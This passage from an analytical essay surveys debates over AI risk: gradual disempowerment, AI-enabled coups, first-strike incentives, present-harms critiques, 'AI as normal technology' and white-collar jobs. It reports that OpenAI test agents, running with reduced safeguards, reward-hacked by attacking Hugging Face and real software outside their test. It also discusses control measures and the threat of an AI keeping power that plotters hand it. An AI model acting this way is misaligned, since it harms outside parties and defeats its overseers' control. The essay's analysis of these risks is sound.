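The blog post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts much of this for ordinary citizens but not for everybody. If AI systems earn no wages, all the income they produce goes to their human owners. The few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies could ask truthful, superhuman AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and they are few enough to make a deal with one another. The post estimates that extreme concentration of power among a few people is about ten times more likely than a world in which AI is aligned but all humans lose power. It adds that letting an aligned AI make decisions could be very good, since people are often selfish or incompetent.

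Defenders of the original argument reply that people can hold formal power without real power. Officials collect British taxes in the King's name, but he has almost no say in how the government spends them. Similarly, an AI might be loyal to a ministry as an institution while the minister signs whatever it puts in front of her. Owning shares may not be much safer than holding office, because shares have value only while the state enforces property rights.

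The example of the monarchy also weakens the defenders' case, because English kings didn't lose power quietly. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I, and a revolution deposed James II. If the comparison holds, powerful people would notice they were losing power and fight back.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a broader version of this objection. He argues that scenarios of gradual decline include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the feedback that would slow the decline, such as protest, regulation and organised resistance. People react to what they expect as well as to what has happened, as when customers who fear that a bank will fail rush to withdraw their money. These reactions don't always help, since a bank run can ruin a sound bank. Jedlička thinks the fight over AGI could itself cause a social upheaval before AGI exists.

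I find the critics more convincing on who loses power. Nobody has explained in much detail how obedient machines would take control away from the people giving them orders. The argument that most citizens would lose their bargaining power is much stronger. Whether a few people at the top are still in charge may not matter much to someone with no job, no savings and no way to threaten the government.

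### Taking power by force

A small group could also use AI to take power deliberately, which Tom Davidson and colleagues called an AI-enabled coup in a 2025 report. Coups are hard today partly because they need so many people. If a plot requires a thousand people to cooperate, and each independently has a 99% chance of doing so, the chance that they all do is about 1 in 23,000. If machines can replace all but ten of them, the chance rises to about 90%. These figures exaggerate the difference, since real coups can survive some refusals, but they show why a loyal machine army would be useful to plotters.

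Gubrud was already worried in 1997 about weapons that never resist an order. Amodei fears that an automated drone army would obey unlawful commands that trained soldiers might object to. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) adds that a group with secret or privileged access to the best systems could use them to persuade key decision-makers. The group might be inside a company. Amodei cites the East India Company, a business that took on many of the powers of a state, and wants checks on AI companies as well as governments.

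His proposals include a ban on using fully autonomous weapons domestically, and a court or legal panel with the power to switch such weapons off. Machines could also learn to respond to legitimate authority instead of just following orders. People who want AI to stay under control would then face an awkward choice, because a machine that always obeys is an ideal tool for a coup, but one that refuses unlawful orders has to judge for itself which orders are unlawful. People planning a coup would also have to trust their AI with enormous power, which it might keep if it turned out to have goals of its own.

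Competition could make a coup harder. If several companies and agencies have systems of similar strength, no single group can easily overpower the others. The danger is greatest when one group is far ahead and few outsiders know what its systems can do.

### Why a lead might tempt rivals to strike first

One country's large lead in AI could be dangerous even if that country never used it. Chan and colleagues warn that if AI progress accelerated very fast, a modest military advantage could become decisive, and that rivals who saw this coming might threaten or attack first. Amodei suggests that a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. A government that believes this has a reason to act while it can still win.

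The calculation can favour attack even when a decisive lead is unlikely. Suppose a government thinks its rival has a 40% chance of gaining one, and that this would be ten times as bad as the war a strike would start. If it is sure the strike would work, waiting looks four times as bad as attacking. At a 5% chance, waiting looks only half as bad, so the government would hold back. Both governments can make this calculation, and each may worry that the other is making it.

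There are good reasons to doubt that the chance would be high. Chan and colleagues point out that AI capabilities may spread to rivals quickly, and that progress in defence could make countries safer. Even a superhuman weapons designer would have to wait for experiments, materials and factories. The strike might also fail. If it delayed a rival's project by only a year, the attacker would have started a war and would still face most of the original danger, from a rival that was now much more hostile.

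These objections make a first strike a poor choice in many cases, but a frightened government might not see it that way. It would have to guess what was happening in a rival's laboratories, and its own advisers might exaggerate. Amodei wants democracies to build a shared lead and deny advanced chips to countries outside their coalition, while trying to bring those countries in over time. The excluded countries could easily see the lead and the chip restrictions as the threat they feared.

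### When the damage would become permanent

According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people who survive are permanently disempowered if they have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and have no realistic way to get it back. This could be true even if they were healthy and rich.

A collapse in wages wouldn't be an existential risk by itself. It could cause mass poverty and years of unrest, but voters could still tax the owners of compute and share out the money. It becomes an existential risk only if people also lose the power to do that. Kulveit and colleagues describe an extreme version in which AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford food, and nobody still has the power to intervene. That could end in extinction even if every machine obeyed its owner.

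A coup in one country would be a disaster, but that country might recover. Dictatorships have ended because soldiers changed sides, because the dictator died, or because freer countries did better. AI could remove the first possibility, and it might weaken the second by carrying out a dead ruler's orders. The third would remain as long as other countries were free. A worldwide dictatorship with an obedient machine army might never end, and it would count as an existential catastrophe even though a few humans were still in charge. Humanity could also recover from a war over AI that killed millions, unless the war killed nearly everyone or left a winner whom nobody could ever challenge.

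Gradual loss of influence is the hardest case to judge because there may be no single day when it becomes irreversible. A country that has handed its courts to AI can take them back while it still has people who know the law and police who would enforce human judges' rulings. After two generations without human judges or police, a vote to bring them back might have no effect.

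## The view that present harms should come first

Machines that could seize control or make everyone's work worthless don't exist yet, but AI has already done a good deal of harm. Some researchers and campaigners want governments to deal with that harm first, and think talk about AGI makes that harder.

The best-known proponents of this view include Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist who wrote *The AI Con* (2025) with Bender. In March 2023 an open letter asked laboratories to pause work on giant AI models, partly because people might lose control of them. Gebru, Bender, Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major, who had written a well-known critique of language models, replied that the real harms were already happening and that companies were causing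 them. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and stop exploiting workers.

### Harms that people have documented

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, an American strike hit a primary school in Minab. It killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps officers choose targets.

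People still dispute AI's part in the strike. American officials quoted in 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of US press reports, said the military had listed the site as a military facility years earlier. Satellite pictures from 2018 showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch. Analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system with no link to the main military database. Some staff expected Maven to flag out-of-date information, while Palantir says it isn't responsible for the data or for spotting flaws in it. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target, and retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision. The Pentagon has not published its findings.

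Both accounts could be true. Armed forces make this kind of mistake without AI, as when an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. But a thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, and Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that operators now have very little time to check what they are about to hit. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on protecting civilians, said such deaths often come from assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up this type of error.

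Other harms are less deadly but can reach far more people, as when chatbots give voters false information. The German group AlgorithmWatch studied safeguards against this in regional elections in Germany and national elections in Switzerland, and found that they did not effectively recognise and protect regional candidates (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*).

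Gebru became known for research on discrimination. In 2018 she and Joy Buolamwini tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The worst program got 34.7% of darker-skinned women wrong, while none got more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men wrong. The companies later improved their programs, which suggests that publishing this kind of evidence works. Courts have yet to weigh some other harms. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT harms minors.

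### Is AGI coming at all?

People who want to put present harms first disagree about this. Bender is close to outright denial. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she argues that the term "AI" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. John McCarthy and his colleagues coined it in the 1950s for a funding proposal, to tie together projects that had little in common. Companies now use it for protein-folding programs, chess engines and chatbots. Bender says these are separate systems built for different purposes, and that the shared label creates the illusion of a single system that can learn anything.

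She is right that the label covers too much, but that doesn't rule out AGI. A single language model can now write software, translate and prove theorems, whatever we call it.

The AI Now Institute, an American group that studies the power of technology companies, made a similar case in 2025. It cited a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. It also cited scholars who say large models can only reflect or remix what people have already made. That claim is hard to maintain now that models have proved conjectures no person had been able to prove. The survey is better evidence, but the researchers answered it before most of those results.

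Others argue only that the risk from AGI shouldn't determine priorities. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues accepted that a superintelligence could cause human extinction, but thought it very unlikely. They wanted some research on the risk to continue, but objected to making it a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. AlgorithmWatch also takes long-term risks seriously but objects to making AGI the sole focus.

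Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, is hard to place in either group. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, Marcus (2026) attacked a viral description of the incident. But he endorsed a response by the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who accepted that the agents had done "unexpectedly bad things" and that companies need much better ways to contain them.

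The milder position, held by Richards and colleagues, is easier to defend because they could be wrong about how fast AI improves and still be right about what governments should do this year. Bender's argument, by contrast, gets weaker each time a model does something new.

### Known victims and possible ones

Governments and researchers can address only so many problems. Richards and colleagues compare extinction by AI with an asteroid strike, which could also kill everyone but is so unlikely that we spend little on deflecting asteroids and far more on clean energy. They accuse people who want to prioritise preventing extinction of repeating Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of hell is reason enough to believe in God. By that reasoning, an infinitely bad outcome outweighs everything else if its probability is above zero, so evidence that it is unlikely makes no difference.

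The case for worrying about AI doesn't depend on infinite stakes, though. Even the sceptical superforecasters' median estimate, a 0.38% chance of extinction by AI this century, works out to about 31 million deaths on average among the 8.2 billion people alive now, without counting future generations. An asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs hits Earth about once in 100 million years, which is a one-in-a-million chance per century. The superforecasters' estimate is nearly four thousand times as high. It may be badly wrong, but it isn't the kind of tiny probability that makes Pascal's wager absurd.

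Even so, a government needs more than an estimate of 31 million expected deaths to decide where to spend its money. It also needs to know what the money would achieve. We know how to correct a chatbot's answers about voting, or check a list of targets against recent satellite pictures, but nobody knows how much a research grant reduces the risk of extinction. A programme that cut the 0.38% risk by a thousandth of its value would save about 31,000 lives on average, but we couldn't tell it from one that had no effect. This uncertainty is a better reason to put present harms first than any claim that AGI is impossible.

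Richards and colleagues also argue that work on extinction may take effort away from known harms, while work on known harms doesn't make extinction more likely and may help prevent it. Researchers can test the first claim with surveys and funding records. The second is too optimistic, because some fixes for known harms work only while people can check an AI's answers. Critch and Krueger warned that such methods could create false confidence about more capable systems.

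People also disagree about how much warning we would get. AI depends on people for its electricity, chips and repairs, so Richards and colleagues expect a superintelligence to want to keep us alive. To do without us it would need a fully automated economy, and to kill us on purpose it would need something like control of weapons of mass destruction. People could intervene before it had either.

However, AI's dependence on people gives them only limited protection. Farmers depend on their cows, but the cows have little control over how they live. For this protection to work, people also have to intervene when they can. There were people between Maven and the missiles at Minab, and a government computer contained warnings about the site, but the strike went ahead.

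Later events have weakened one of their arguments. They asked why researchers who believed in the danger didn't want to stop AI research, and suspected that most researchers didn't believe in it. According to *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026), the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX were urging a slowdown by September 2026. The following month Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, called for a ban on superintelligent AI.

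### Who is to blame when AI does damage?

Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026), in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, object to saying that the AI models "went rogue" in the Hugging Face attack, because the phrase makes the models sound like the culprit. By their account, OpenAI was testing its models on exercises in breaking into software. It had trained the models to be very persistent, removed many of their safeguards and left them running for weeks with too little supervision. When the exercises seemed impossible, the models attacked real software outside the test. They call this reward hacking, which means earning a high score on a task in a way its designers did not intend, and they hold OpenAI fully responsible.

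The account that angered Marcus, by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, described "secret AI civilizations" that rose and fell inside OpenAI. Such language may lead readers to wonder about the AIs' motives and forget to ask who removed the safeguards. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'* (2026) advises reporters to avoid it. The Philadelphia Inquirer column *AI error or not, Iran school bombing is a permanent stain* (2026), published days after the Minab strike, makes a similar complaint. It argues that Americans were to blame and that the debate about AI was obscuring their responsibility.

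These are good reasons to hold companies and governments liable, but they don't show how dangerous the machines are. If a zoo leaves a gate open and a tiger gets out, the zoo is entirely to blame, but the tiger is still dangerous. Hattiangadi and colleagues go further, saying the facts give no support to the claim that more capable models would probably destroy humanity. One incident can't establish that. But if a company was careless with agents it could still stop, there is little reassurance in that about agents it couldn't stop.

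People who fear an AI escape often blame the companies too. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Writing from the political left, where scepticism about extinction risk is common, Futrelle (2026) argued in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* that the summer's incidents were a reason both to be afraid and to regulate aggressively.

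### Does fear of AGI serve the companies?

AI Now argues that AGI has become "the argument to end all other arguments". Almost any investment looks worthwhile if AGI is about to cure diseases and fix the climate, and there seems little point in slowing down if somebody is bound to build it. AI Now thinks warnings of extinction have much the same effect, because they make flawed products look all-powerful and encourage an arms race with China. As a recent example, Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, cites Donald Trump, who told the United Nations in September, after weeks of warnings about superintelligence, that whoever wins superintelligence "wins".

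Lennard finds the timing of the chief executives' warnings suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball complains that journalists treat people who build AI as the natural authorities on whether it will kill us. He thinks the industry has spent years promoting the idea that no one else can understand its technology.

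The warnings also followed a summer of disclosures about agents attacking other companies' computers, which is a simpler explanation for their timing. Telling customers that a product may kill them is unlikely to help sell it, and Lennard notes that AI stocks had fallen. Turing had nothing to sell when he raised the concern in 1951, and Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely about the danger. Financial interests can also push the other way. One of Richards's co-authors is a vice president at Google, which could expect lighter regulation if nobody worried about extinction. A financial interest doesn't make either Richards's argument or Amodei's wrong.

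A more specific charge is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage. Suppose a safety licence costs $50 million a year. A company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.25% of it on the licence, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million couldn't afford one. In a plausible case given by Richards and colleagues, restrictions on releasing models openly might stop a dangerous system from spreading but could also make it harder to prevent monopolies.

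The industry's political spending, though, suggests that not all of it wants such rules. The super PAC Leading the Future, a fund that can spend without limit on American elections, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. According to Hashim and Irwin, its purpose was to discourage politicians from regulating AI. By mid-October 2026 it had spent $28.4 million, including $8.2 million against Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress who had sponsored a New York law that puts safety duties on the largest AI developers. Bores lost to a candidate who also wants aggressive regulation.

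AI safety groups also spent money on the other side. Public First, which is backed by Anthropic, gave $3 million to a super PAC supporting Scott Wiener, a Californian politician who has long worked on AI safety laws. Tomorrow Together announced $4 million in spending. Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation to Leading the Future after OpenAI's staff objected.

This makes it hard to believe that AI companies as a group invented the fear to get themselves regulated. It doesn't rule out self-interest at Anthropic, which might support a law both because it thinks the law is right and because it expects to cope with it better than its rivals. Whether a particular law favours incumbents depends on who has to comply. A licence that every developer needs would protect large companies, but duties that apply only to the largest ones would mostly burden them.

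### Does the worry rest on an ideology?

In a 2024 paper, Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued that both the desire for AGI and the fear of it come from a group of related movements, which they called "TESCREAL". The letters stand for:

- transhumanism, which wants to use technology to go beyond human biology
- extropianism, an early and optimistic version of it
- singularitarianism, which expects runaway machine intelligence
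- cosmism, which looks forward to humans spreading into space and merging with machines
- rationalism, here an online community devoted to better reasoning
- effective altruism, which tries to calculate how to do the most good
- longtermism, which gives great weight to the far future

Gebru and Torres trace these movements to twentieth-century eugenics and its hope of breeding better humans. They think that people who promise an AGI utopia and people who warn of an AGI apocalypse both believe AGI will decide humanity's future, and that both groups overlook the people AI has already harmed.

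Loi and colleagues focus on longtermism's arithmetic. If there could be 10 million billion people in the future, reducing the risk of extinction by one in a billion would be worth 10 million lives on average, more than almost anything a government could do for people alive today. They object that the probabilities in such calculations are guesses, and that the method has no good way to count rights or dignity. It may also miss slower routes to disaster. For instance, human rights abuses could weaken democracy until countries can no longer cooperate against a serious threat.

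This is a strong objection to letting extinction override every other concern, but a weak one to the claim that AI could escape control, because an idea's origins don't determine whether it is true. Turing and Good described the danger decades before effective altruism or longtermism existed, and Russell's argument requires only that people alive now want to stay alive. The label also groups people who want AGI as soon as possible with people who want to ban it.

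Gebru and Torres also make an argument that doesn't depend on ideology. Engineers can test a bridge because they know what it is for and what loads it must bear, but nobody can write a complete set of tests for a machine meant to do everything. Gebru and Torres conclude that developers should build systems with limited, well-defined purposes. Someone who fears AGI could fully accept this argument. Torres doesn't dismiss the subject of extinction, and in *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral* (2026) says that the world's predicament has worsened since 2017 and describes an "existential mood", a set of common assumptions about how likely our extinction is and how soon it could come.

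### Is the race for AGI more dangerous than AGI?

Hattiangadi and her five co-authors published their article in November 2026, after two months of warnings that AI could kill everyone by 2030. They argue that the case for a significant risk depends on companies achieving AGI soon, and that nobody knows how to achieve it. Anyone who knew how, they say, "would have done so already". The companies therefore have to hope that AI systems will work out how to do it. Chan and colleagues predict that AI research will be fully automated by 2028, but they don't specify what progress that would take, and there could be obstacles in hardware, data or our understanding of intelligence. Hattiangadi and colleagues conclude that any rational estimate of the risk "should be minuscule".

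Hattiangadi and colleagues' conclusion that the risk is minuscule doesn't follow. The obstacles they describe are good reasons to doubt the date of 2028, and they once call the claim that AGI is near "highly uncertain". But a highly uncertain claim could easily have a probability of 10% or 30%. If the chance of AGI in the next few decades were only 10%, and the chance of catastrophe given AGI were 5%, the total risk would be 0.5%, or one in 200. Few people would board a plane with those odds. For the risk to be minuscule, AGI would have to be close to impossible or almost certainly safe, and they would need to show one or the other.

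The lack of a roadmap doesn't show this. Developers didn't know how to write a program that proves famous conjectures, but they trained one that does. Hattiangadi and colleagues ask why machines should be able to work out how to build something more intelligent than us when we can't. The same proofs rule out the general principle that machines can't get ahead of us, because they show that machines can sometimes find what their makers couldn't. They don't show that machines can find a route to AGI, which may be a much harder problem. An argument about what companies will achieve soon is also weak evidence about the risk in 2050.

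Hattiangadi and colleagues also expect AI to account for 3% of global energy consumption by 2030, with fossil fuels meeting most of the increase. They say the world must cut greenhouse gas emissions by 18% before the end of the decade to have even a slim chance of avoiding climate catastrophe, and that warming could otherwise reach 2.8°C by 2100.

The 3% may be too high. In 2025 the International Energy Agency projected that all data centres, including those that don't run AI, would use just under 3% of the world's electricity in 2030, and electricity is only about a fifth of the energy people use. Power stations produce roughly a quarter of greenhouse gas emissions, so 3% of electricity would mean a little under 1% of emissions, or slightly more than 1% if that electricity all came from fossil fuels. If AI used 3% of all energy, its share of emissions would be around 3%. On these estimates,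 giving up AI completely would achieve between about an eighteenth and a sixth of the cut that Hattiangadi and colleagues call for, which is a lot for one industry but leaves most of the cut to be made elsewhere.

In 2023 Richards and colleagues, who also want to put present harms first, called AI's emissions "minuscule" compared with those of computing as a whole. Their figure is out of date because AI has grown enormously since then, but their comparison with construction and transport, which together produce more than a third of carbon emissions, is still useful.

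To decide whether the race is more dangerous than AGI, we would need to know how much AI's emissions add to the risk of a climate catastrophe. Suppose climate change has a 1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and AI's 3% of emissions raises that chance by 3%, or 0.03 percentage points. That is less than a tenth of the superforecasters' estimate for extinction by AI. AI's emissions might add more risk than this if they pushed the climate past a tipping point, but the damage from some tipping points takes a very long time. The forum post *Will AGI arrive before the worst climate tipping points* gives the example of the West Antarctic ice sheet, whose melting we could make inevitable fairly soon but which would take much longer to melt. So the energy argument works only if the risk from AGI is already tiny, which is not established in the first half of the article.

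Hattiangadi and colleagues are more convincing when they say that we shouldn't count on AGI to solve climate change in time. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, has argued for building more data centres partly because he thinks AGI has a better chance of solving the problem than people do. Gebru has mocked this as a way to stop people asking about the environmental damage caused by building AGI. Data centres are certain to produce emissions, but the AGI that is supposed to make up for them may not arrive, so it makes sense to charge companies for the pollution now. Limits on new data centres would also slow the race to build AGI, which many people who fear AGI want for other reasons.

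## The view that AI is a normal technology

Some people who think talk of superintelligence is misguided still expect AI to change most of working life. The best known are Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, who set out their view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool, that people can and should stay in control of it, and that its largest effects will take decades to arrive. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant.

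In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor reduced the argument to the idea that a long chain of causes separates gains in AI's abilities from their effects on society. People have to build products, buy them, learn to use them and reorganise work around them, and they can influence what happens at each step. On this view, governments should therefore worry less about how fast the models improve and more about how people use them.

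### Four stages, each with its own speed

The chain begins with invention, when researchers produce a new method or a more capable model. Innovation follows, when companies turn the model into a product. The rest of the chain is diffusion, the technology's spread into everyday use. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan splits diffusion into early adoption, when individuals and firms start using the product, and adaptation, when organisations, laws and habits change to suit it.

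In drug development, for example, researchers may train a model that predicts which molecules will block a protein involved in a disease. A software company then has to build the model into a program for chemists and find out where its predictions fail. Drug companies have to buy the program, learn to use it and trust it enough to change which molecules they make. Those molecules still have to go through clinical trials, and shortening the trials may require regulators to accept new kinds of evidence, such as computer simulations of how a drug behaves in the body.

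Suppose discovering a drug takes four years, and trials and approval take eight. If AI cuts discovery to a week, patients get the drug after about eight years instead of twelve. A model ten times as good could shorten discovery by at most one more week. Some of the eight years is paperwork, but some is spent waiting to see whether patients relapse or develop side effects.

The other stages also have delays. A model can pass the bar exam and still be a poor legal assistant, because lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions and can't use a tool that sometimes invents cases. Self-driving cars took decades, partly because they had to learn on real roads, where companies could deploy them only gradually. Factory owners at first gained little from replacing the steam engine with an electric motor. The big gains came later, when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the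 building. Some institutions barely change at all. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of American air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology.

### Ability, power and control

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that much of an AI system's power depends on things outside it, such as the money, equipment and legal authority that people give it. A system can't get those just by improving its own design, so a more capable system isn't automatically a more powerful one.

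AI might outwit people, however, so a lot depends on how far its abilities can exceed ours. Machines are far better than people at chess, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect few important tasks to be like chess. They predicted that AI won't do much better than trained teams with simple software at forecasting events such as elections, because much of the difficulty is due to chance. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. Alexander objected that there is no reason evolution would have made humans as good at forecasting as anything could be. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they are comparing AI with people who have tools, including AI tools, so better AI improves both sides. That answer is reasonable for a ministry or a bank, but it is less reassuring for people who don't have such tools at hand, such as a pensioner alone on the phone with a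 very persuasive machine.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can control a machine cleverer than they are. Many banks require two signatures on a large payment, and this works even if the second person is less clever than the first. Developers can similarly give an AI system only the access it needs, keep a record of what it does, and cut it off automatically when it does something unusual. None of this requires the system to be aligned. According to the guide, this kind of control needs no scientific breakthrough and "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

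The events of 2026 make that last remark look too optimistic. Ordinary precautions might well have stopped the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view of what is possible. But OpenAI, one of the richest companies in the field, hadn't taken enough of those precautions. It was also still testing the agents, whereas the guide places AI's risks at deployment, after development.

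### Why they prefer resilience to limits on who may build AI

If AI is a tool, its dangers look more like those of earlier technologies. Preventing accidents is mainly the job of the companies that build and use it, and of each industry's regulators. Misuse is often easier to stop at the point where it would do damage. A shop and a fraudster might ask a model for the same persuasive email, and nothing in the request shows which is which, but a spam filter or a bank may still catch the fraud. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to increase inequality, as other technologies have in capitalist societies, and Narayanan tells audiences to worry about unchecked capitalism instead of superintelligence.

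"AI as Normal Technology" argues that some defences against superintelligence would make more ordinary dangers worse. Suppose a government allowed only three trusted companies to build powerful AI. Inspectors would have fewer laboratories to watch, but the companies and the officials supervising them would gain enormous power, which could make a coup easier.

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather invest in resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) compares resilience with nonproliferation, which means restricting who can build or obtain dangerous AI. Nonproliferation has partly worked for nuclear weapons because they need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. The methods for building AI are widely known, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. To keep dangerous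 abilities from spreading, a government might have to license every new model, ban open ones and control what researchers publish. If someone then found a much cheaper way to train models, these controls could all fail at once, and society would be unprepared.

Kapoor and Narayanan's main example of resilience is computer security. For years, anyone, including criminals, has been able to download free programs that find software flaws far faster than people can. Defenders still did well because they had better access to their own systems and used the same programs to find and fix flaws. For biological weapons, Kapoor and Narayanan want companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA and governments to track dangerous materials. These measures would help whether or not an attacker had used AI.

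The essay answers the journalist Derek Thompson, who agrees that AI's economic effects will be slow but thinks its dangers justify extraordinary restrictions. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that slow diffusion gives little protection against misuse, because an attacker can use AI without the years of reorganisation that a hospital may need. They also admit that the American government is bad at the patient, coordinated work that resilience requires. This is a serious problem for their proposal, because hospitals, schools and power grids would be exposed if the work didn't get done.

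Governments don't have to choose only one of these policies. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who works on AI policy, agrees in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that dangerous abilities will spread. But it often takes a couple of years for an ability that needs a world-class computing cluster to run on a gaming chip, and she wants to use that time to build defences. Anthropic's Project Glasswing similarly gave selected organisations early access to a model that is very good at hacking so they could secure their software. Kapoor and Narayanan call such efforts important but insufficient. A head start of a few months might be enough to repair a widely used web browser, but not to modernise every small hospital's computers.

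### What they said in November 2026

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announced a new research organisation, STABL. They call advanced AI transformative, and they expect its abilities to keep improving quickly and very capable models to remain widely available. They still think that people and organisations will change more slowly than the models, and that this will determine how quickly AI changes society.

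Kapoor and colleagues place themselves on a chart with two axes, one for how seriously people take AI's potential and one for how seriously they take the obstacles to its effects. Technological determinists take only the potential seriously. They include chief executives who promise a century of progress in a few years and some of the industry's fiercest critics, who think the main way to stay safe is to slow the models down. Defenders of the status quo take only the obstacles seriously and want to keep existing professions and rules as they are. Kapoor and colleagues say this attitude has led people to resist self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers.

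Determinists expect superintelligence to cure nearly every disease soon, while defenders of the status quo point out that drug trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials are slow, but ask which parts could safely be faster. Readers who take "normal technology" to mean scepticism can easily miss that the view is partly a programme for speeding up AI's benefits.

They have changed their emphasis on automated AI research. In the 2025 guide they said the field was nowhere near automating AI research, and that doing so wouldn't lead to superintelligence anyway because the external obstacles would remain. They now say they take the possibility seriously and want early warning of it, although the agents they have tested couldn't yet do open-ended research.

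The forum post *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* questions whether "normal" is the right word, citing an interview in which Narayanan seemed to foresee AI that could make most of a chief executive's big decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor have said that "AI as Technology" would have been a more accurate title but wouldn't have conveyed their disagreement with people who treat AI as an exception.

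A bigger difficulty is knowing what would prove them wrong. They call their thesis almost tautological and say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about it. That is fair, since the thesis is about how long AI's abilities take to have effects. But it means that the proofs and programs AI has produced in 2026 can't settle whether the thesis is right, so we have to look at how quickly AI is changing the economy.

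### How fast is AI spreading?

Chatbots reached many people quickly. Narayanan cites early American figures showing that about 40% of adults used generative AI, which produces text and images. But they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, or 12 to 84 minutes of a 40-hour week. If AI makes people 25% more productive during that time, overall productivity rises by 0.125% to 0.875%.

The number of users is therefore a poor measure of diffusion, because someone who asks a chatbot to improve one email a week counts the same as a programmer whose agents write nearly all her code. These figures also come from the first few years of chatbots, before agents could do a day's work on their own, so they probably understate how much people use AI now.

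### What has happened to jobs

If AI were already replacing workers on a large scale, we would expect to see it first in office work. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI, published a report on American white-collar jobs. According to Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, the report found about 31.9 million such jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if they had kept growing as they did from 2005 to 2019. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The shortfall in white-collar jobs comes mostly from companies not hiring people, rather than from layoffs.

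The researchers say that AI may not explain the whole gap, because interest rates rose and companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. The size of the gap also depends heavily on the trend they chose. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Gad Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's own chief economist, estimated a gap of about 3 million by assuming that a similar group of industries would have kept growing by 1.9% a year, as they did from 2015 to 2019. A sector with 30 million workers in 2019 would have 34.2 million in 2026 if it grew by 1.9% a year but 32.6 million if it grew by 1.2%, a difference of 1.6 million jobs that comes from the assumed growth rate rather than from AI.

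Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports that employment in the main white-collar industries peaked in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. Hardly any company could have replaced its staff with chatbots by then, so something other than AI must have started the decline, though AI may have prolonged it. The same industries have continued to produce more with fewer people, which could be the result of automation or of firms cutting staff they hadn't needed.

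*AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) lists Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation among RAISE US's partners. It's hard to say which way these ties would bias a report, since a company selling AI would want employers to think AI can do office work but wouldn't want voters to blame it for unemployment.

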